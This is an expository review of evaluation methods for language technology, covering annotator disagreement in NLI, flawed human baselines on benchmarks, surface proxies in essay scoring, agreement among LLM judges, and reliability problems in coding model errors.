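Some items have no single right label because competent readers understand them differently. One example pairs the premise "A woman is being kissed by a man" with the hypothesis "A lady is being kissed by a man". A reader who treats "lady" as a synonym for "woman" will choose entailment, while one who thinks "lady" implies something more will choose neutral.

In *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues chose 50 NLI pairs as clear-cut and 50 as controversial, and gave them to nine graduate students in three teams. The team with SNLI's guidelines reached an agreement of 72.1 on the clear-cut pairs and 51.9 on the controversial ones. The team with more careful guidelines reached 76.7 and 52.5, and the team with only brief definitions of the labels reached 50.8 and 38.9. The teams were small, so the exact figures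 mean little, but all three agreed less on the controversial pairs.

The students also rated each pair's difficulty from 1 to 5. Kalouli and colleagues propose adding such a score to NLI datasets so that researchers can give clear-cut pairs more weight in training and report results for controversial pairs separately. Within a team, the score identified disputed pairs. In the team with SNLI's guidelines, agreement was 20.6 on the pairs the students found unusually hard and 72.1 on the rest. But the team without proper guidelines found the task easiest, with an average rating of 1.5, and agreed least on the clear-cut pairs. A difficulty score is therefore useful alongside the raters' individual labels but a poor substitute for them.

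According to Kalouli and colleagues, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that disagreements about NLI items persisted when they collected more ratings and gave raters more context. The 2020 dataset ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each item, enough to show how raters' opinions are divided.

When competent readers disagree about an item, a small panel can easily give it the minority's label. Suppose 60% of them would call a pair neutral and 40% would call it entailment. A random panel of five, the number of votes behind each validated SNLI label, would choose entailment by majority 32% of the time. A model that always gave the more popular answer would therefore match the gold standard on only 68% of such items. With 100 raters, the less popular label would win only about 2% of the time.

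Even a reliable majority label hides how many raters disagreed with it. If 60% of raters label an item neutral and 40% label it entailment, a model that assigns those same probabilities and a model that assigns 100% to neutral are both right when only the top label counts. To compare each model with the distribution of human labels, a researcher can add up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares, then halve the sum. The result is 0 for the first model and 0.4 for the second. This comparison needs many labels per item, because the standard error of a 60% share is 22 percentage points with five raters and five points with 100.

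Researchers should replace the single label with a distribution of labels when qualified raters understand the guidelines but still disagree after discussion and more context. If the guidelines are vague, the researchers should fix them first. If the answer can be worked out, as in the physics problems, dissenting labels are mistakes, and a distribution would only preserve them. Asking raters for a short reason, as Kalouli and colleagues did, helps distinguish a different interpretation from a careless error.

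The purpose of the dataset also matters. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, advise researchers to decide in advance whether to record a range of views or have raters apply one view set out in the guidelines. Either could be reasonable for hate speech. Keeping the individual labels also lets researchers run the tests by Calderon and colleagues and Omar and colleagues.

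### How benchmarks measured human performance

By 2023, the best systems had beaten the human score on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks and on both versions of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Declerck and colleagues examined how the benchmarks' creators had obtained these human scores. The table lists some of the SuperGLUE tasks, with the highest score among the five leading systems in the last column.

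| Task | How the human score came about | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC (word senses) | Average of individual scores on 300 of 1,400 items | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC (reading) | Majority vote of four native speakers on all 166 items | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| RTE (inference) | Majority vote of five workers on 500 of 3,000 items | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| ReCoRD (reading) | 2,257 crowd workers, paid about $3.60 an hour | 91.7 | 96.4 |
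| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Majority vote of five workers on 100 items | 89.0 | 92.4 |

On most tasks, people answered only a sample of the items the systems did. With 100 items, the human score of 89.0 on BoolQ has a 95% interval of roughly 83 to 95, which includes the best system's 92.4. The workers also had little reason to try hard. Pay for ReCoRD was very low, and workers on the first version of SQuAD were advised to finish five questions in two minutes.

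The scoring on that first version of SQuAD probably made people look worse than they were. The human score came from comparing one worker's answer with the other workers' answers. Two people can understand a passage equally well and still highlight slightly different words, whereas a system trained on thousands of such answers can learn how much people usually highlight. The systems led by 8.3 points in exact matches on this version and by 4.1 points on the second, where a majority vote determined the human answer, although the questions had also changed.

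Faulty labels put careful readers at a further disadvantage. One SuperGLUE passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the question of whether washing your hair with shower gel is bad has the gold answer "true". In another item, about what affects a moving object, "Mass of the object" is labelled correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. A person who reads these items properly loses points, while a system may have learned a pattern in the training data that leads to the expected answer.

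The systems had therefore beaten a particular set of human scores, which does not show that their reading was superhuman. Declerck and colleagues do not claim that people were still better, either. Four of the five systems now scored between 67.8 and 72.9 on the diagnostic items that had exposed weaknesses in GLUE's leading models in 2019. People scored 76.6, so much of the earlier gap had closed. The fifth system scored −0.4, which is chance level, despite having some of the best scores on the other tasks.

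This critique concerns specialised systems from 2023 and earlier, so it does not settle how today's models compare with people. It does suggest that, for a fair comparison, people and models should answer the same items, and researchers should train and pay the people properly and publish each person's answers along with the majority vote.

### Schlegel's framework for reading tests

Correct labels and a fair human score are not enough if the questions require little reading. Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, devised a way to check both the answers and what it takes to find them. An annotator examines a sample of questions, passages and expected answers along these dimensions:

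- Answer type: whether the answer is a phrase from the passage, a paraphrase or something the reader must produce, or whether the passage contains no answer.
- Factual correctness: whether the expected answer is wrong, or debatable because the passage supports several answers or a more precise one.
- Reasoning: for example, arithmetic, cause and effect, or combining facts from different sentences.
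- Knowledge: whether the reader needs facts or common sense from outside the passage.
- Linguistic complexity: for example, synonyms, pronouns and words such as "almost" that change the meaning of a sentence.
- Lexical cues: how far the words of the question alone give away where the answer is.

They applied the framework to 50 items from each of six datasets. One annotator labelled all 300 items, and a second checked a fifth of them. To measure lexical cues, they trained a simple classifier to find the sentences containing the evidence for the answer, using only each sentence's position and its word overlap with the question. The last column of the table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its chosen sentences that contained evidence with the share of all evidence sentences that it found.

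| Dataset | Wrong answers | Debatable answers | F1 from lexical cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 6 | 17 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA | 1 | 12 | 0.26 |
| ReCoRD | 0 | 4 | 0.34 |
| MultiRC | 5 | 14 | 0.40 |
| NewsQA | 5 | 16 | 0.26 |
| DROP | 0 | 5 | 0.66 |

In total, 17 of the 300 answers were wrong and another 68 were debatable. One question asked how long to cook six pounds of pork, and the passage recommended 25 minutes per pound. The expected answer was that the passage did not give the cooking time. The rates for individual datasets are rough because each is based on 50 items, and people could disagree about which answers are debatable.

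DROP had no wrong answers and few debatable ones, but its evidence was the easiest to find from lexical cues. The F1 scores are not strictly comparable, since some datasets have much longer passages to search. Even so, a dataset with accurate labels can still contain lexical cues that reveal where the answers are. One HotpotQA question, for example, asks for the 2010 population of the city 2.1 miles southwest of an air force station. A reader is supposed to identify the city from one passage and find its population in another, but "2010" appears only in the sentence that contains the answer.

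The samples also left out much of what makes reading difficult. Every answerable NewsQA question needed only simple retrieval. None of the 300 items required a reader to infer the order of events, beyond comparing dates or numbers, although the models that De Santis and colleagues tested did worst at this. Schlegel and colleagues found a few negations, but hardly any other words that change a sentence's meaning while barely changing how it looks.

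They illustrate what was missing with a question about the longest touchdown in a game. The passage reports that Brady scored a 42-yard touchdown and "almost scored" a 50-yard one, so a model that ignores "almost" will pick the wrong number. Schlegel (2021) tested leading reading-comprehension models of the time on similar questions in his doctoral thesis, *Emerging Evaluation Paradigms in Natural Language Understanding*. Several failed to process such words correctly, and he suggests this was partly because they lacked relevant training examples.

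## When high agreement itself rests on surface features

Even with a sound gold standard and a fair human baseline, a grader can match the experts' scores by measuring something the experts were not judging. The oldest example is essay grading, where better essays also tend to be longer and use a richer vocabulary.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Essay graders usually score on a scale, such as 1 to 6, so researchers mostly use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

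weighted κ = 1 − Σ *Wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ* / Σ *Wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ*, with *Wᵢⱼ* = (*i* − *j*)²

Here *Oᵢⱼ* is the number of essays that got score *i* from one grader and *j* from the other, and *Eᵢⱼ* is the number expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each score.

Suppose a teacher scores 100 essays from 1 to 4, giving each score to 25 essays. Two programs also use each score 25 times, and both match the teacher on 60 essays, so both have a Cohen's kappa of 0.47. On the other 40 essays, the first program is always off by one point and the second by two. The average squared difference from the teacher's scores is therefore 0.4 for the first program and 1.6 for the second, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. This gives a weighted kappa of 1 − 0.4/2.5 = 0.84 for the first and 1 − 1.6/2.5 = 0.36 for the second.

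The same quantity can be written in terms of the correlation *r* between the two graders' scores, their standard deviations *s₁* and *s₂*, and the difference *d* between their average scores:

weighted κ = 2*r s₁ s₂* / (*s₁*² + *s₂*² + *d*²)

Agreement can therefore fall when a grader ranks the essays differently, uses a wider or narrower range of scores, or marks consistently high or low. If two graders have the same average score and spread, weighted κ equals *r*.

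### Grading essays without reading them

Automated essay scoring dates from the 1960s. As Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, the first system predicted human scores from features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Its inventor, Ellis Page, openly distinguished the quality a grader cares about, such as apt choice of words, from a proxy that a computer can measure, such as the share of uncommon words. Later programs added more proxies. E-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), measures features such as grammatical errors, the length and rarity of words, and the number and length of an essay's parts, then adds them up with weights chosen to best reproduce human scores. ETS has used it alongside human graders on the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school.

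Such programs can match human graders closely. Shermis (2014), who led a 2012 comparison of nine companies' programs on eight sets of school essays, reported that the programs did well on five of seven measures and came close to human performance on the other two. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, objected that the study compared the human graders with each other but compared the programs with an official score. On four of the eight sets, the official score was the higher of the two human scores, so a program could gain by rounding up. Those four sets also tested understanding of a text more than writing, and Perelman thought that a program counting key phrases could do very well on some of them. Even so, Perelman reported that the programs had a higher weighted κ than the human pair on five of nine sets of scores, and three of those five did not use the higher-score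 rule.

A rough calculation suggests that a program that only counted words could agree with human essay scores almost as well as a second human grader does. In ASAP 2.0, a collection of 24,728 essays by American school students, the correlation between the human scores and the number of words is 0.71, according to *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026). If the program's scores had the same average and spread as the human ones, it would therefore reach a weighted κ of about 0.7. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) reports that the human graders' agreement with each other is 0.745.

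### The BABEL essays

In 2014 Les Perelman of MIT and three students built the BABEL generator, a program that produces essays with the surface proxies for quality but no meaning. It takes up to three keywords and generates mostly grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. One essay includes the question "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" Perelman and the students submitted the essays to a practice website for the GRE, where e-rater scored them on a scale from 1 to 6.

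All 38 essays that received a score got a 4, 5 or 6. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, reports that 16 got the top score and that 14 of those had between 950 and 999 words. His complete list of scores, in *BABEL Generator*, shows that the four essays that got a 4 were the shortest, at 481 to 536 words. None of the essays had content that could explain the differences in score.

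Researchers at ETS confirmed the weakness on a larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They ran 106,239 BABEL essays through the 2014 version of e-rater, which gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version with a new measure of coherence gave many of them lower scores, but still much higher than they deserved. The essays had varied sentences, transition phrases, sophisticated words and no spelling mistakes, and e-rater's formula added these up to a high score.

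Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to detect BABEL essays. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays and flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays from real exams. However, the classifier uses e-rater's features, and BABEL's vocabulary barely overlaps with that of real candidates. The classifier probably detects BABEL's style rather than the absence of meaning, so it might miss nonsense written in plainer words.

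Perelman replied that the detector addresses a problem that doesn't exist, because no candidate can run BABEL during an exam. He worries more about candidates who memorise long words and pad their essays. The evidence on that is mixed. In an earlier ETS experiment, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman points out that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. The BABEL essays prove that e-rater could give high scores to meaningless text, but they are weaker evidence of how easily a real candidate could exploit this.

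### Language models as essay graders

Language models can grade an essay from written instructions, without a fixed list of proxies, but their agreement with people varies widely. Li and colleagues gathered 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025, most of which used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Weighted κ ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 and was above 0.30 in most studies.

Models can also agree with each other when they do not agree with people. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), weighted κ between models and human graders of university essays ranged from −0.04 to 0.02. The models' agreement with each other on coherence, originality and the overall score was modest but statistically significant.

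Kucia and colleagues checked whether five open-weight models favoured long essays. The best, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, reached a weighted κ of 0.60 on ASAP 2.0, which is below the estimate for counting words. Its scores correlated with length at only 0.47, compared with 0.71 for the human scores. Kucia and colleagues infer that the model kept more strictly to the content criteria than people did, but random error could explain most of the difference. The model's scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.6. Adding enough random error to the human scores to produce that correlation would lower their correlation with length to about 0.6 × 0.71 = 0.43.

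On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by people learning English, the model's scores correlated more strongly with essay length (0.33) than the human scores did (0.18). Random error cannot explain this difference. The model may have given some weight to length, or to something that goes with it, but a correlation of 0.33 is too weak for length to be the main basis of its scores.

The ELLIPSE results also show that a low weighted κ can come in large part from stricter grading. The model's agreement with human graders was highest on cohesion, at 0.57, and lowest on grammar, at 0.20, although grammar is closer to the surface of the text. Its grammar scores were about one point below the human graders' scores on a scale from 1 to 5. By the formula for weighted κ, removing that offset would raise the grammar figure to about 0.49.

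### When LLM judges agree with each other

Developers now use language models as "LLM judges" to grade all kinds of text, both to rank other models and to provide rewards for training them. They often take agreement between judges as a sign that the scores are reliable. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that the judges may instead agree because they all give higher scores to fluent, confident and well-formatted text.

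They gave 100 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, to 32 models. Three leading models of late 2025, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, scored the outputs from 1 to 10 on a checklist for each task. They used 11 settings of temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, for a total of 105,600 gradings.

When Song and colleagues ranked the 32 models by average score, the judges' rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. On single outputs from the same model, the average correlation between judges was only 0.72. Averaging accounts for much of this gap. Each model's average covers 100 outputs, so errors that vary independently between outputs shrink to about a tenth of their size, while the models' averages ranged from 1.2 to 7.8. However, averaging would not remove a bias shared by all the judges, so the 0.99 correlation does not rule one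 out.

To test for a shared bias, Song and colleagues made each judge go through four steps before giving a score:

1. State what it knows about the subject and the type of text.
2. List biases that could affect its judgement, such as a preference for length or formatting.
3. Write its own rubric, a set of criteria with five dimensions suited to the task.
4. Score each dimension, citing evidence from the text.

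They applied this to the outputs of two models. The average correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for Qwen3-235B. They then varied how much of the rubric the judges shared.

| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, each wrote its own rubric | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| The names of five dimensions | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A full rubric written by Claude (Gemini and GPT only) | 0.61 | 0.65 |

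The figures for separate rubrics are well below the 0.43 and 0.53 in the main comparison, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Averaged over the two models, sharing only the names "content", "style", "structure", "language" and "creativity" raised agreement from 0.24 to 0.62. Song and colleagues describe this gain of 0.38 as 62% of total agreement and conclude that much of the agreement reported between judges comes from the shared rubric. That is plausible, but it does not make the agreement shallow. Human experts also need common guidelines, since two people who grade different qualities have no reason to reach the same score.

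### Better judging or more noise?

Some cases do seem to show better judging. One task asked for an investor pitch for an education company in China, and the output projected rapid growth in after-school tutoring, although China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. Gemini first gave it 9.9 and Claude 9.3. After the knowledge step, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT gave 3.7, both citing the ban, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. Agreement fell because only two of the three judges identified a serious problem. In another case, all three identified invented figures in a financial report, and their scores were within 0.15 points of each other.

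Song and colleagues also argue that noise would have lowered agreement in every field. Instead, agreement rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, and fell by 0.06 in literature. They suggest that knowledge gave the judges common standards in fields that have them and brought out differences of taste elsewhere. But noise could still have increased in every field, with shared standards outweighing it in some. The field results are also hard to reconcile with the overall fall of 0.14 to 0.22. Finance and politics reportedly lay between the other fields, so agreement fell by nearly that much in none of them.

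The experiment also changed two things at once, since the judges stated their knowledge and wrote their own rubrics. When Gemini and GPT used the rubric that Claude had written after stating its knowledge, their agreement was 0.61 and 0.65, close to the original 0.64 and 0.67. This suggests that most of the fall in agreement came from using different rubrics, not from bringing in knowledge.

Song and colleagues had no human scores, and they acknowledge that they cannot say which method is more accurate. The pitch shows that judges can agree on a high score while missing a decisive flaw, but the average fall in agreement does not show how often this happens.

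### Fluent answers about Igbo culture

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) used human scores and found a sharp split between language and content. Its 296 questions cover the culture of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria, and were written using community sources and checked by native speakers. Each question exists in English and Igbo, and in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The eight models' results differed greatly between the two forms. On the same 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87% of the time, but only 2.3% of its written explanations were fully correct.

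A native-speaking linguist graded the explanations from 0 to 2 on four qualities. Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as an LLM judge, graded the same explanations except its own, which left 1,238 for comparison.

| Quality | Weighted κ | Rank correlation | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | 0.83 | 0.89 | 91% |
| Fit to the situation | 0.26 | 0.88 | 22% |
| Cultural accuracy | below 0.12 | – | – |
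| Cultural richness | below 0.12 | – | – |

The judge ranked the answers for fit to the situation much as the linguist did, but its scores averaged 0.79 points higher on a three-point scale. Its scores for cultural accuracy and richness were also too high, and they barely agreed with the linguist's. A single combined score could have hidden these differences because the two agreed on language.

The linguist gave every answer the same score for richness as for accuracy, so the last two rows are effectively one result. Almost all of those scores were 0, which makes κ unstable but doesn't explain why the judge's scores were so much higher. Easy cases may partly explain the high agreement on linguistic quality, because the smallest models often produced completely broken text when prompted in Igbo, and this is easy to tell from fluent text.

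The study also used only one human grader, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from that person's own standards. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an old model by 2026, and only 26% of its own explanations were fully correct, so it probably lacked the knowledge to grade the others. A stronger judge might do better, so the study is best read as a warning about using a judge that doesn't know the subject, rather than as a measure of what current judges can do.

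### Near experts and deep experts

The choice of human graders can also affect how good an LLM judge looks. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied one such judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which grades long research reports on computer science questions. The judge scores how much of the expected answer a report covers, whether each paragraph is relevant, and how well the citations support the claims.

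They compared the judge with experts in two settings. In the near-expert setting, four people each graded reports on five existing questions in or near their field. In the deep-expert setting, five people each wrote five questions about subjects they knew intimately, usually from their own research, and graded reports on them. The experts compared each report with two others on the same question and could call a pair a tie.

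| Agreement between judge and experts | Near experts (60 pairs) | Deep experts (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Coverage of the answer | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Whether citations support claims | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a near expert more than a deep one. The overall figures support this, but the samples are small. A rough 95% interval for the 7.7-point difference runs from −9 to 24, and relevance showed the opposite pattern. The questions and one of the report-writing systems also differed between the settings. The judge and experts had consistently disagreed about the replaced system, Elicit, so removing it should have made the deep experts agree with the judge more, not less.

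A follow-up also supports their conclusion. The experts reviewed cases where they and the judge had disagreed about relevance, this time seeing the judge's reasons. Near experts switched to the judge's answer more often than deep experts, who more often called the disagreement a matter of opinion. A plausible explanation may persuade graders who know the subject less well, which would make near experts a weaker check on a judge that writes such explanations.

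### Finding out what the agreement rests on

Researchers should measure agreement separately for each quality and ask the experts to rate that quality directly. In the near-expert setting, the judge's coverage scores matched the experts' overall preferences on only 25% of pairs, but matched their ratings of coverage on 58%. The lower figure alone would have made the coverage score look useless, because the experts' preferences also depended on other things. Reporting the correlation and the average offset beside weighted κ also helps, since a strict grader can have the same κ as an ignorant one.

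Agreement on single items matters when each score is used on its own, such as to grade a student or reward one output in training. In the main part of their study, Hwang and colleagues found a rank correlation between the judge and the experts of 0.40 over whole systems, but 0.25 over individual reports. The judge agreed with the experts on 52% of pairs, which was close to the human ceiling because the experts agreed with each other on only 55%.

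If the quality depends on specialist knowledge, deep experts should set the standard. To isolate the effect of expertise, near experts and deep experts should grade the same reports on the same questions, with at least two people in each group.

The most direct check is to pull surface and substance apart. An editor can take a polished, accurate report and make a plainly written version with the same facts, a polished version with a decisive fact wrong, and a version that is both plain and wrong. Suppose the scores come out like this:

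| Version | Judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Polished and accurate | 9 | 9 |
| Plain and accurate | 6 | 8 |
| Polished and wrong | 8.5 | 3 |
| Plain and wrong | 5.5 | 2 |

Plain writing lowers the judge's score for a report by three points and the experts' score by one, while the wrong fact lowers the judge's score by half a point and the experts' by six. If nearly all ordinary reports were either polished and accurate or plain and wrong, the judge and the experts would rank them the same way, and their agreement would look excellent.

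## Analysing errors without misreading them

A model may agree with experts by relying on surface features, so it makes sense to look for signs of this in its errors. In error analysis, researchers read a sample of outputs and sort the failures by kind and likely cause. The resulting counts are useful only if other people would sort the failures the same way, which is harder to achieve than it looks.

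### How to code a sample of outputs

1. Draw a random sample of the model's wrong answers and another of its right answers.
2. Read some of them and write a definition of each kind of error, with an example that fits and one that nearly fits.
3. Have two people code the sample independently. They should give each item every label that fits, and have an "unclear" option.
4. Calculate κ for each label separately. Revise any definition that the coders applied differently, then code a fresh sample.
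5. For each suspected shortcut, write down how the model should behave on new or edited items if the suspicion is right, and how it should behave if it is wrong.

Small samples give only rough estimates of how common each kind of error is. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) surveyed ten published error analyses, which covered 50 to 200 errors each, 85 on average. If a category makes up 20% of 85 errors, its share of all the model's errors could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. A kind of error that accounts for 3% of failures will be missing from a random sample of 50 about one time in five.

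Experts can interpret even simple definitions differently. Wu and colleagues asked ten people with experience in machine reading comprehension to reproduce part of an earlier error analysis, including the category "imprecise answer boundaries", where the model highlights slightly too much or too little of the passage. On average, the participants rated their confidence that they had captured this category at 4.8 out of 5, but their versions of it covered between 13.8% and 45.2% of the model's errors. One participant counted answers that were off by at most two words on either side, while another required a high overlap with the correct answer.

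Coders need to be able to give a failure several labels because one failure often has several features. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, studied 536 failures by systems in which several language models share a task. Three people independently chose every category that applied and then the main one. Their agreement on the main category was 0.62 (Fleiss' κ). A fourth person reviewed each case, and the final labels differed from the three coders' combined labels in 21% of cases.

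An overall κ can hide a category that raters can't apply consistently. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu, 2026) examines how compressing small models changes their reasoning. Two people sorted 300 outputs into six categories with a κ of 0.906, and a language model then sorted all 30,000. When a second model checked 600 of them, the two models agreed on 81% of the cases of skipped steps, but on none of the 36 cases in which an early error spread through otherwise sound reasoning. One main finding is that compression almost eliminated these errors in the smallest model, where they had made up 15.8% of failures. Oladri and colleagues mark this category as less certain, and because the two models never agreed on it, the drop could come from the first model's labelling as easily as from compression.

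### Coding every item in ANLI

The most thorough hand coding of an NLI dataset is in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2022). It covers all 3,200 development items of ANLI, which people wrote over three rounds to fool a series of models.

Three researchers read items from the first round and merged their notes into a scheme of 40 inference types, grouped under a few broad headings. An item got a tag only if a person would need that kind of inference to reach the correct label, so containing the word "not" was not enough for the negation tag. Items could have several tags. In one example, the passage describes a German industrialist as one of the first to warn the Allies about the Holocaust, and the hypothesis calls him the only person to do so. The correct label is contradiction, but the model predicted neutral. The item is tagged for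 implied meaning and ordinal numbers because the reader has to work out what "one of the first" implies.

A linguist with ten years of training coded every item, which took several hundred hours. A second expert recoded 300 of them. The two agreed on 72% of decisions about broad types and 91% about narrow ones, and Williams and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50%. But chance agreement is much higher for rare tags. The experts agreed 95.3% of the time on one tag for dates, although the linguist never used it and the second expert used it 14 times, so its κ is 0. The published counts are enough to estimate a rough κ for the other tags. The last column of the table shows the average probability that the best model, ALBERT-XXLarge, gave to the correct label.

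| Broad type | Examples | Agreement | Approximate κ | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Dates, ages, counting | 88.6% | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| Basic | Negation, comparison, idioms | 69.2% | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Reference | Pronouns, names, family relations | 64.5% | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| Reasoning | Outside facts, plausibility | 59.1% | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| Tricky | Word order, implied meaning, wordplay | 64.5% | 0.2 | 0.56 |

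Williams and colleagues tested eight models of the time. Three were the models that ANLI's writers had tried to fool, and the other five had been trained on several NLI datasets, including ANLI. Tricky inferences were the hardest overall. Among the common narrow types, the models did poorly on outside facts, working out what a phrase refers to, negation and sentence structure. The κ is about 0.7 for negation but only about 0.2 for the other three, so the finding about negation is the most secure. The others may depend on where one linguist drew the boundaries between types.

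The frequency of each type also reflects how people built the dataset. Numerical items fell from 41% of the first round to 20% of the third, partly because the later models had trained on earlier rounds and were less likely to get such items wrong.

These results describe models from around 2020. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that the largest Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models, which had not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, still scored below 70% on ANLI's third round. Their findings also suggest that some apparent NLI errors are not errors. They read 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had got wrong and found some ambiguity in all of them. In one case, 31 of 100 people had chosen the model's answer. In another, most people had chosen the model's answer rather than the gold label. The model also sometimes matched the gold label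 when most people had chosen a different answer.

### When the order of the tests decides the result

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tried to measure a reasoning failure called "Compositional Collapse" and documented how the measurement went wrong. The failure occurs when a model identifies a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. For example, a model might write that a rate changes partway through and then use the first rate throughout.

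Twelve models attempted school mathematics problems in eleven languages, which produced 2,316 usable records. The problems came from only eight basic templates, so the records are far from independent. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each answer was right and quoted any evidence for each kind of failure. Most of the 1,546 wrong answers got the label "collapse", which was the most common label for all twelve models.

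However, 775 of the failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category. In 761 of them, the two categories were collapse and "Reasoning Drift", where the early steps are right but a later mistake carries through to the end. These overlap because a model that drops a quantity halfway through has usually made such a mistake. To give each failure a single label, the program ran its tests in a fixed order and stopped at the first match.

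| Evidence in the wrong answer | Share of failures | Label if collapse comes first | Label if drift comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse only | 26.4% | Collapse | Collapse |
| Drift only | 14.9% | Drift | Drift |
| Both | 49.2% | Collapse | Drift |
| None | 8.5% | Other | Other |

The remaining 1% also had formatting errors. Collapse therefore accounts for 76.4% of failures when its test comes first and 26.4% when it comes last, although the models' answers are the same. Testing for drift first makes it the most common category in eleven of the twelve models. The exception is Claude Sonnet 5, which was inspecting its own answers. Only 10.9% of its failures had evidence for several categories, either because those failures were clearer or because it treated its own work differently.

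Four of the models solved less than 10% of the problems, and their failures overlapped the most. Even among the other eight, 39% of failures had evidence for several categories. The share of failures with any evidence of collapse doesn't depend on the order, and it ranged from 50% to 90% across models. It still depends on whether the inspector recognises collapse correctly.

### Was the category or the inspector at fault?

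To check the inspector, Beesetty had native speakers, one for each of the eleven languages, judge 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with the inspector on whether an answer was right (κ = 0.93). For the 142 answers they considered wrong, they also judged whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

| | Person: collapse | Person: not collapse |
|---|---|---|
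| Inspector: collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Inspector: not collapse | 14 | 34 |

The inspector and the native speakers agreed on 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7%. Chance agreement was 45.7%, so κ was only 0.09.

By itself, this κ could mean that the category was too vague for anyone to apply, or that the inspector applied it badly. Beesetty therefore had a second native speaker of each language judge the same 142 answers. On the 121 answers where both people gave a definite judgement, the κ between them was 0.66, while the κ between each person and the inspector was below 0.1. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so the low agreement was mainly due to the inspector applying it badly.

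Checking the inspector against another model would have been misleading. On the same 121 answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a κ of 0.33 with the inspector but less than 0.1 with either person. The two models had the same instructions and shared some misreadings.

The instructions turned out to explain most of the problem. The people and the inspector had received different ones:

- The inspector's definition included parts of a problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the people's definition covered only parts it had noticed.
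- The inspector had to look for evidence of every kind of failure in every answer, which may have encouraged it to find some. The people answered a single yes-or-no question about answers they had already judged wrong.
- The people saw an example of collapse and the inspector did not.
- The inspector had to judge answers against the reference answer.

Beesetty then gave the same inspector model the exact instructions the people had used. On the 106 answers where it and both people gave a definite label, its κ with the second group of people rose from 0.15 to 0.64. It now found collapse in 44% of the answers, close to the people's 41 to 42%. The model's labels under the two sets of instructions agreed with each other at a κ of only 0.20.

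The experiment changed all four things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. The agreement between people is also limited evidence, because they had all seen the same example and may have adopted the same narrow reading of the category. Even so, a low κ between a model and a person can come from the prompt, and ruling out a vague category as the cause requires a second person.

### Two mistranslated problems

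The inspector's errors also tended to be in one direction, finding collapse too often. It found collapse in 66% of the 142 wrong answers, 1.8 times the 37% found by the first group of people. Beesetty split the results by language to find the source of the excess, which led to two problems about puppies.

In the English version, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", which makes 702 spotted puppies. With 99 more spotted puppies from elsewhere, the answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots". A model that reads them correctly will count only the other 99 puppies and answer 11%, which the benchmark marks as wrong. All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages.

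The inspector compared the models' answers with the reference answer of 89% and often concluded that the models had picked up the information about Ibrahim's puppies but used it wrongly. It labelled 27 of 32 such answers as collapse, while the two groups of people applied that label to 4 and 8. One Chinese reviewer noted, without being asked, that the model had not counted Ibrahim's puppies because the text did not mention their spots, so the apparent reasoning failure was due to a translation error.

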